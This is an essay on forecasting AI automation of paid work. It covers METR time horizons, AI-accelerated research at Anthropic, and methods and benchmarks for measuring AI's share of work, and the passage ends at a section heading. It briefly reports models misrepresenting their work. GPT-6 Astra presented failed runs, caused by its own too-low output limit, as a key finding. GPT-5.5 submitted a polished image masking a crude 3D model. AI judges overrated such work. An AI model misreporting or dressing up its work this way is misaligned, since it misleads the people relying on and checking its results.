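People often read more into the graph than METR does. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR explains that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because its human testers come to each task without background knowledge. An eight-hour task is therefore what a new hire could do in a day, and an architect who has worked with the same client for two years gets much more done in a day than a new hire would. The tasks are also self-contained, come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be checked by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when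 graders judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

METR has found that AI's time horizon is growing at similar exponential rates in other fields, but from different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field is a thousand times shorter than in software, that field is about ten doublings behind. Ten doublings take three years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and almost six if it doubles every seven. So if AI is improving as fast in its weaker fields as in software, its weakness there delays automation by only a few years. If it is improving much more slowly in those fields, the software trend is little help in forecasting them. On freelance projects, task length is not even a good predictor of whether AI succeeds.

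The AI companies' own work is a more realistic test. OpenAI found that agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's estimate of 27 hours. Success also varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

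In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer than figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The comparison is rough, because Naam estimates the METR horizons from a general index of AI capability, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. Even a gap of 33 times would be only five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short record, but if this continues, METR's trend is a poor guide even to the work of AI researchers.

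### AI that speeds up AI research

In November 2026 the debate shifted from time horizons to evidence from inside Anthropic. METR staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

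The published estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

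Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI is causing the speedup. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the explanation.

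Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment, so the redactions don't suggest that the findings are false. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement or rely on the published numbers, which are consistent with almost no acceleration.

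The acceleration may also be narrow. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for faster progress on several measures of AI capability and found it on three, mostly in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these fields, where many tasks have results that can be checked. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

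Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's work. One is that AI will soon automate AI research fully, and he thinks the report strongly supports this. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, an outcome known as an intelligence explosion. For that to happen without ever more computing power, each improvement in AI has to lead to a larger or faster one. Davidson breaks the loop into three stages:

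1. Better models do more research work. The recent increase in research labour from AI was large, so this stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
2. More research work produces more total research effort. It might not, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and AI that proposes a thousand experiments helps little if the company can run only ten. Progress has already roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing, which rules out the strictest versions of this objection. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing could slow things down later.
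3. More research effort produces better models. Davidson finds slightly more support for this than before, since some recent progress came from improvements that were simply easy to make, such as those from reinforcement learning.

He concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought but that it "could go either way". Even without one, he expects automated AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

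### What the AI Futures Project is predicting

METR's assessment led to some of the earliest dates that prominent forecasters now give. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, a company with this AI would, roughly, rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

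Neither date is a forecast for automating labour in general. The first is about one occupation in a handful of companies, and the second leaves out physical work. Both also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI down much, which is already in some doubt. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from around the start of December that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI had also called for a slower pace.

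Simple extrapolations of recent progress, of how much AI helps staff and of how much research Anthropic has automated give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's main model, restricted to scenarios in which AI already makes progress 1.7 times faster, gives a median of February 2027. But METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the forecast, so the agreement between these methods is weaker confirmation than it appears. Only three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the main model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, and Lifland and colleagues don't yet know why it was wrong. They were right to change the forecast after such a large surprise, but the model's predictions for 2027 can't be treated as precise when it was so wrong about the present.

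OpenAI is aiming for a slightly later date, March 2028, to have an automated AI researcher that still works under human supervision. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. These decisions may be harder to automate than coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work whose success is slow to confirm, and models still trail people on METR's judgement tasks.

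### From AI research to all other work

If AI takes over AI research by 2028, it could automate other work soon afterwards, because AI research consists of giving machines new abilities. A system that does this better than any person could presumably work out how to train AI for law, accounting or controlling robots. If Davidson is right that progress would be two to three times faster, ten years of progress at the old rate would take about three to five years, and less if the feedback loop got stronger. Someone who thinks the remaining weaknesses would have taken human researchers a decade to fix could therefore reasonably expect general automation in the early 2030s.

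The argument works best for weaknesses that researchers can fix inside a computer, with better training methods or more capable models. Other kinds of work also require information from the world. To learn which building details keep out damp, an AI has to find records of how past buildings fared or wait several winters. Much of what experienced workers know isn't in any public dataset, and firms may be unwilling to share it. Automating physical work, such as wiring houses, also requires manufacturing robots. A superhuman AI researcher might find ways to learn from much less data, as people do, and could design better simulations. But nobody has yet automated AI research, so there is no record of how quickly progress would spread from it to other work. The time-horizon trend doesn't show this either, since it mostly covers the kind of work that AI companies do themselves.

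### Would a breakthrough put everyone out of work?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no advance in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and firms and workers adopting those products. Each stage has its own delays. Even if a model passes every legal exam, a law firm still has to learn when it makes mistakes, connect it to the firm's files, satisfy insurers and reorganise staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. They also expect many people to move into jobs directing and checking AI.

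*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and had immediate military consequences. After an announcement of AGI, people would dispute whether it met the definition, and employers would still have all the work of adoption ahead of them.

Narayanan's argument that adoption will be slow is a good one against expecting mass unemployment in the week after an announcement. It is weaker against a forecast of general automation of labour, because that forecast doesn't depend on adoption. He could be right even if AI became able to do all desk work in 2028.

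People who expect rapid change reply that sufficiently capable AI would do much of the work of adoption itself. Factories had to rebuild their floors to benefit from electric motors, but a firm doesn't rebuild its office for a new employee, who reads the files, asks colleagues questions and learns how things work. An AI that could do the same would need little special software. AI companies have quickly handed their own coding over to AI, which gives this argument some support, although these companies are unusually keen to use AI and have unusually expert staff. Customers and laws, such as the licensing rules for architects, could still slow adoption.

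Narayanan's argument is therefore stronger for present models than for the AI that Lifland and colleagues expect. Present models are brilliant at some tasks and unreliable at others, so employers need time to learn where they can use them. They would need much less time with the expected AI, which would outperform top experts at nearly everything. The two sides came close to agreeing on this in a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if they came soon. They mainly disagree about whether anyone is about to build them.

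### Earlier predictions that it was close

Researchers have forecast automation too early before. Herbert Simon, whose forecast of a computer chess champion was thirty years too early, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised people to stop training radiologists, saying it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Almost a decade later, hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Driverless cars also arrived years later than their developers had promised.

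Simon based his forecast on little more than a few programs that solved puzzles and proved simple theorems. Today's forecasters have measurements covering several years and hundreds of tasks, so his failure is only weak evidence against their forecasts. Hinton's mistake is more relevant. He had good evidence that AI was getting better at reading scans, but he treated that task as the whole job. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Anyone who predicts the end of office work from software time horizons alone is making the same mistake on a larger scale.

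Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress recently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, though METR's November figure of 27 hours, on different tasks, was close to her original guess. A prediction that AI will do all human work by 2030 covers both software and AI research, where some forecasts were too cautious, and whole jobs, where Simon and Hinton were too hasty.

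## How can the share of human work that AI covers be measured?

Hinton treated one of a radiologist's tasks as the whole job. To avoid making the same mistake about the whole economy, a forecaster needs to know what share of paid work AI can already do. That share depends heavily on what the forecaster counts.

Suppose an assistant at an architectural practice has five tasks. Writing up meetings, listing doors and windows, and estimating energy savings take her 12 hours a week. Coordinating with engineers and visiting building sites take the other 28. If an AI system can do the first three tasks to a professional standard, it covers 60% of her work measured by tasks (3/5) but 30% measured by hours (12/40). It has not automated her job, because the practice still needs someone for the other two tasks. If she spends four hours a week checking the AI's work, the practice saves only eight hours,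 or 20% of her week.

Weighting by wages matters when we add up jobs that pay differently. Suppose two people each work 40 hours a week, one for $20 an hour and the other for $80. If AI can do half of the lower-paid person's work, it covers 25% of their combined hours but only 10% of their combined wages. If it can do half of the higher-paid person's work instead, it still covers 25% of the hours but 40% of the wages. Hours are better for measuring how much work is left for people, while wages better reflect what the automated work is worth. Researchers often count tasks instead, mainly because lists of tasks already exist.

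There are four main ways to estimate coverage:

| Method | What it counts | Out of what | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating task lists | Tasks that a rater thinks AI could speed up | All tasks listed for an occupation | Treating help as completion |
| Usage records | Tasks for which people use an AI product | All listed tasks, or all recorded conversations | Treating use as success, and lack of use as inability |
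| Tests on sampled projects | Projects on which AI meets a professional standard | All projects in the test | Choosing unusually tidy or unrepresentative work |
| Automating one's own workplace | Tasks, or parts of tasks, that meet the staff's standard | A few tasks that the staff chose | Generalising from one employer |

### Rating lists of tasks

The O*NET database lists 18,796 tasks across 923 occupations. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4 model of whether a language model could at least halve the time such tasks take, with no loss of quality. A task scored 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if the chatbot would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

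GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still use its ratings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), for example, uses them to group occupations when it tracks employment.

An occupation's exposure score can easily be mistaken for the share of its work that AI covers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, 2026) describes the score as the share of an occupation's tasks "exposed to LLM automation". But if AI halved the time needed for every task in a job, the job's exposure could be 100% while a person still worked half the original hours and AI completed no task alone. Mertens and colleagues use a finer scale with five levels of time saved, from under 10% to over 75%. This scale still measures how much AI helps, and even at the top level a person may have to finish the task.

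The score of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is also arbitrary, and changing it has a large effect. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the Americans who work in occupations with exposure above 0.5. Using the 2023 ratings, they found 36.2 million when tasks that need extra software scored 0.5, 5.5 million when they scored 0, and 74.1 million when they scored 1. The cut-off exaggerates the swing, because a small change in an occupation's exposure can add all its workers to the count or remove them.

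Mouchel and colleagues write that no data can settle how much credit to give, but forecasters still have some basis for choosing. General automation of labour is about what machines could do, and AI now writes a great deal of software. A task that lacks only an ordinary connection to a company's database should therefore get most of the credit, and one that needs software nobody knows how to write should get none.

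Newer ratings are not necessarily more certain. Mouchel and colleagues had seven recent models rate every task twice, first from a short description and then with added context, which included news and research about AI, facts about working conditions, and instructions to find the step that takes most of the task's time. The added context reduced the estimated number of workers in highly exposed occupations from 69 million to 39 million.

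Scores for some individual occupations changed even more. Paralegals rose from 0.53 in the 2023 ratings to 0.86 in a version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match records of Claude use, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. AI did not get worse at transcribing speech in those three years, so the two ratings must be based on different definitions of the court reporter's task.

Different ratings can also appear to agree more than they do. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning. Across occupations, its scores have a correlation of at least 0.91 with the 2023 ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the physical tasks, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43. The agreement is therefore mainly that a chatbot can't do physical work. The two ratings measure somewhat different things, so some disagreement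 about desk work is reasonable, but a forecaster can't treat them as interchangeable.

### From tasks to hours

O*NET reports how often workers do each task, but not how long it takes them. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimate the missing durations. They asked GPT-5.2 which of two tasks takes longer to do once, for every pair of tasks in an occupation, and turned the answers into a ranking. Then they looked for durations that fit the ranking and fill a seven-hour working day:

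w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ = 7

Here w is the number of hours a task takes each time, and f is how many times a day a worker does it. A 20-minute task that a worker does five times a day takes 100 minutes of a 420-minute workday, or about 24%.

Measuring exposure by working time gives very different results from counting tasks. By the usual weighting, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, but these are tasks like keeping records and writing treatment plans, which take only 16% of the therapist's time. For actuaries, the exposed share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of working time, because they spend most of the day on a few long analytical tasks. Ranking occupations by hours instead of tasks replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed, and nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs.

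These are estimates, and nobody timed the workers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 or 11 people in each of five occupations to rank their own tasks by length, and the model's rankings agreed with the combined human ranking about as well as a typical worker's did. But a correct ranking doesn't give exact durations, and for 64% of occupations they had to drop part of the ranking to find any solution. The 89% figure for actuaries is therefore uncertain, though it probably reflects their working time better than 37% does.

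Weighting work by pay would make AI's reach look larger than weighting it by hours does, because higher-paid workers tend to be more exposed. Mouchel and colleagues find that under the 2023 ratings, average exposure was 0.18 among the lowest-paid fifth of workers and 0.50 among the highest-paid fifth.

### Records of what people use AI for

Usage records have the advantage of showing what people actually do with AI. Anthropic matches anonymised Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. In the version that Mouchel and colleagues analysed, a task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in the data, and it counts for more if people hand it over to Claude than if they work on it with Claude. Only 7.6% of tasks had any recorded use by this standard.

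That is a poor estimate of what AI can do. A task may be missing because AI fails at it, because few people have tried using AI for it, or because the people who do it, such as lawyers, use a specialised product instead. Anthropic's measure also excludes any task that scored below 0.5 in the 2023 ratings, so it can't independently confirm those ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a paper on working conditions and AI exposure, rejects a similar mixed score as independent evidence of adoption for the same reason.

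Other figures from usage records are instead shares of all conversations. In its June report on the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) notes that computing and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of Claude use, compared with 4% of US employment. This shows who uses Claude, but it doesn't mean that Claude does 30% of computing work. A surge in personal conversations could lower the figure even if Claude did the same work as before.

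Data on AI use also doesn't show whether the work succeeded. Anthropic's classifier identified some output, such as a report or an explanation, in 93% of conversations, but a client who receives the report may still reject it. The January 2026 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* added a measure of success based on Claude's answers to questions about the transcripts, though a transcript usually ends before anyone has relied on the work.

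The records are more useful for distinguishing tasks that AI helps with from tasks it completes. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task and then adds little or no further input. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has a single human prompt. The requests are similar, so much of the difference comes from how people choose to work and which product they use.

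Whether people use AI to automate tasks or collaborate with it may matter for employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 fell or grew more slowly in occupations where a larger share of AI use was automated. It found no clear pattern for collaborative use. This is only a correlation, and economists still disagree about how much AI has affected hiring of young workers.

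Anthropic has also asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do on its own. In the linked sample of about 9,700 respondents, the estimates were higher than recorded use but lower than the theoretical ratings. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Experienced workers may know better what the job requires, or they may do harder work. An average across chatbot users can't represent the workforce, especially the many people whose work is physical.

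### Testing AI on sampled projects

A test can directly measure how many of a set of projects AI can complete. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. This rate covers only those 240 projects, though people often talk as if it covered all remote work.

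*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the Remote Labor Index with two other tests. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks, devised by experts, from 44 occupations. Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In February 2026 the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. Scores have risen since, but the spread shows how much they depend on which tasks a test includes.

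The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of animation, design and other multimedia work, at which AI was especially weak. Its projects also took people 29 hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval and two for APEX-Agents. Mercor refined the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for AI. This helps distinguish good models from better ones, but a score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that AI covers 30% of a banker's work.

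All three tests leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. The AI gets one set of instructions and can't ask the client to clarify them. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply exactly the information the task needs, whereas an employee has to find it among old emails or already know it. APEX-Agents is more realistic because it includes irrelevant files, but somebody still had to put the relevant ones there.

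These simplifications make coverage look too high, but poor scaffolds can make it look too low. The first evaluations on the Remote Labor Index gave the AI only an hour per project and little of the software it needed. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean that professionals delegate more of their work to AI and check it, not that AI can do their whole jobs.

### Should a test cover the whole economy?

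OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of a leading model, so a test of leading models should cover the fields where those models will matter most. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

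This is a sensible way to compare the best models. It could also give early warning of faster progress, because automating AI research could speed up progress everywhere else. But GDPx can't measure the share of human work that AI covers. The numerator of that share should include a routine government letter that a cheap model can write, even though nobody would pay for a leading model to write it. Badly paid tasks that no model can do still belong in the denominator.

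Some models score lower on GDPx in cybersecurity, biology and alignment because safety filters block their answers. An employer who wants the work done today should count a blocked answer as a failure, but a forecaster who wants to know what AI could do shouldn't, because the developer can change the filter without making the model more capable.

### Automating one's own workplace

Some researchers have tried the most direct method, giving AI their own work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, asking AI to rebuild an interactive economic model, write an article and publish one. It failed all three. After about forty comments, Claude's article was still so flawed that Ho would rather have started again.

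Unlike most tests, Ho's experiment included his own unwritten preferences about what a good article is like. He thought Claude's unfamiliarity with them was part of the problem, along with its weak data analysis. A new human colleague wouldn't have known them either, but could have learned them over several months. An employer could find out how much of a failure comes from missing knowledge by running the same task twice, once with only the instructions and once with the notes, past work and feedback that an experienced employee has seen.

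*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to more of Epoch AI's regular work. In October, the best models met 65% of the requirements it would use to judge a human employee's work, yet staff would have rejected or revised the result of every task. AI's coverage therefore drops from 65% to zero if one counts finished tasks instead of requirements.

The errors were sometimes in the most important part of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who didn't check the setup could have published a false result. A partial score would still give the AI credit for everything else it got right.

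Mertens and colleagues' study shows the same effect of the quality bar on a much larger set of tasks. The high success rates they project for 2030 are for minimally sufficient work. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the chance of success never exceeded 50% when the work had to be "superior". An employer might accept minimally sufficient work for an internal memo but not for a contract, so a single quality bar for all work would be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

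Epoch AI's method is also biased towards understating AI's share of work, and this bias will grow with time. The staff removed a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks leaves more room to measure future progress, but it also takes work out of the total being measured once AI can do it. A workplace that kept doing this could report low scores until AI had taken over nearly everything. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on Epoch AI's tasks. That result covers the remaining tasks, but a measure of AI's share of work should also count the chart-making that AI already does.

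### Work that is on no list

Steve Newman complains in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* that people predict AI will soon do everything humans can, but nobody in AI has bothered to describe what humans do. He quotes a joke that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis before it can reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston.

Newman's essay uses an example he credits to Kathy Pham, planning a child's summer activities. A parent has to compare dates and prices, but also decide whom to ask, when to remind them and which answers to double-check. A technical support worker similarly has to notice when she is stuck and work out which colleague can help. Newman points out that tests rarely measure these abilities because they are hard to score.

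Newman's complaint is a little too strong, since O*NET does catalogue thousands of tasks. But a description like "answer customers' questions" leaves out whether the worker must remember last month's software fault or persuade an engineer to fix it. Several of the abilities Newman says are missing are part of almost every task, so adding a few more tasks to the list would not solve the problem.

AI also creates work that older task lists don't include. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many employees now build tools to monitor the agents instead, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". AI could therefore cover every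 task on a list from 2023 and still leave people with plenty to do. It might later take over the monitoring as well, so new work doesn't guarantee lasting jobs.

### What a forecast needs

A coverage measure that could support a forecast would start with a random sample of paid work, including physical work. Researchers could ask workers at random moments what they are doing, which would capture tasks missing from task lists and weight each activity by its hours. They would also record wages so that anyone could recalculate the result.

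The AI would need the same files, tools and background knowledge as the worker, and the chance to ask questions. The person who normally receives the work would decide whether it was good enough, ideally without knowing who had done it. The AI's cost would include the pay of people for the time they spend supervising it and correcting its mistakes. The results would also have to show which tasks in each job the AI doesn't cover, because high coverage may change little if one of those tasks is a bottleneck.

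To show a trend, researchers would have to give each new generation of models the same tasks, including those AI had already mastered. They would report newly created work separately, so that a change in people's jobs didn't look like a change in AI's ability. They would also need to keep the tasks out of training data, or replace some of them with similar ones.

This would be expensive. Ho estimates that paying experts to do GDPval's 1,320 tasks once would cost around $700,000, not counting the design and grading of the tasks. A smaller test can still help with part of the forecast. If its bias stays about the same from year to year, it can show how quickly AI is improving at the kind of work it tests, even if it misstates the share of the whole economy's work that AI covers.

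## How much paid computer work can AI complete today?

In November 2026, the best AI model completed about 40% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs. A year earlier, the best agent had completed 2.5%. Results on other tests of computer work range from zero to 74%, mostly because the tests define work and success differently.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

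The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that people had already sold. They drew on 358 freelancers from the platform Upwork and cut an initial 550 projects to the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, the time it took and the price. Together the projects cover 23 fields and over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

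In one architecture project, the client supplies a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wants an accurate floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. In a different project, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover.

For each project, three human evaluators vote on whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. High agreement is weaker evidence of reliable judgment when AI fails almost every project, as it did at the launch, because evaluators would agree even more often if they failed every project without checking the work.

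### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The November scores below come from Anthropic's published comparisons, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
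| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, are only one project apart. If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score is about six percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the rise since July.

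Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1% in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* and in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of every other model at the time.

The rise reflects both better models and a better test setup. At launch, the testers allowed each agent $30 of computing and an hour of work per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor for projects that needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The models also ran in their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, with an added ability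 to see the screen and use a mouse and keyboard.

The July setup also added a critic, a separate agent that opens the finished files, checks them against the brief and sends them back for revision until it approves them or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The published scores don't include any older model in the July setup, so we can't tell exactly how much of the rise from 4% to 16% came from better models rather than changes to the setup. Two results suggest that better models account for a large part of it. Brand and Burnham note that the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, and it still scored only about 4%. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold, though with a larger budget.

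The budgets also affect whether AI can compete on cost. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), more than the freelancers' average price. The true figure was lower, because the testers chose a limit that most projects would not reach. With a success rate of 41.3%, the same limit would mean at most $363 per success. Scale Labs publishes its own measure of cost savings, but it counts a failed project as saving nothing and leaves out what the client paid for the failed attempt.

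### Why people still do the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge, an agent that opens both versions of the work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The testers adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human evaluators. Then they used it on two newer models:

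| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge overstated success by a factor of two to three, but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. So it could help compare the models, but not measure how much work any of them can do.

The Center for AI Safety says this is because judging the work requires the same skills as doing it. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to come from was crude and misshapen. A person can find this out by opening the 3D model in the right program, but an AI judge that can't use the program well may only look at the picture.

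The critic may have made the problem worse. In July, agents revised their work until an AI critic approved it, so the judge received work already selected to look good to an AI. A judge adjusted on work made before the testers introduced the critic would then score the new work too high, even if the old and new work were equally good.

AI judges should improve as models get better at using ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the models that produce the work are improving too, and a judge that catches one generation's mistakes may miss the next generation's.

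Because of the same problem, the share of labour a client can save is lower than the automation rate. Suppose a firm gives AI ten projects that would each take a person 11.5 hours, and AI gets four of them right. The firm doesn't know which four, so someone has to inspect all ten. If each inspection takes two hours, the firm spends 20 hours to save 46, a net saving of 26 hours out of 115, or 23%. If a reliable AI judge did the inspections instead, the firm would save 40%.

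### Longer projects are not harder

The Center for AI Safety also grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers. The July models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

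This is a problem for applying METR's time horizons to work in general. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report is 27 hours at 50% success. Half of these projects took people less than 11.5 hours, so that horizon would suggest that AI can complete well over half of them, but the best model completed 41.3%. More importantly, changing the number of hours would not make the time-horizon curve fit these projects, because the curve has the wrong shape.

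If success doesn't depend on a project's length, the share of working hours that AI covers in these projects should be close to the share of projects it completes, although a few very long projects would make the hourly figure less precise. By contrast, for the massage therapists and actuaries in the previous section, counting hours instead of tasks changed the answer a great deal.

### Documents, spreadsheets and legal questions

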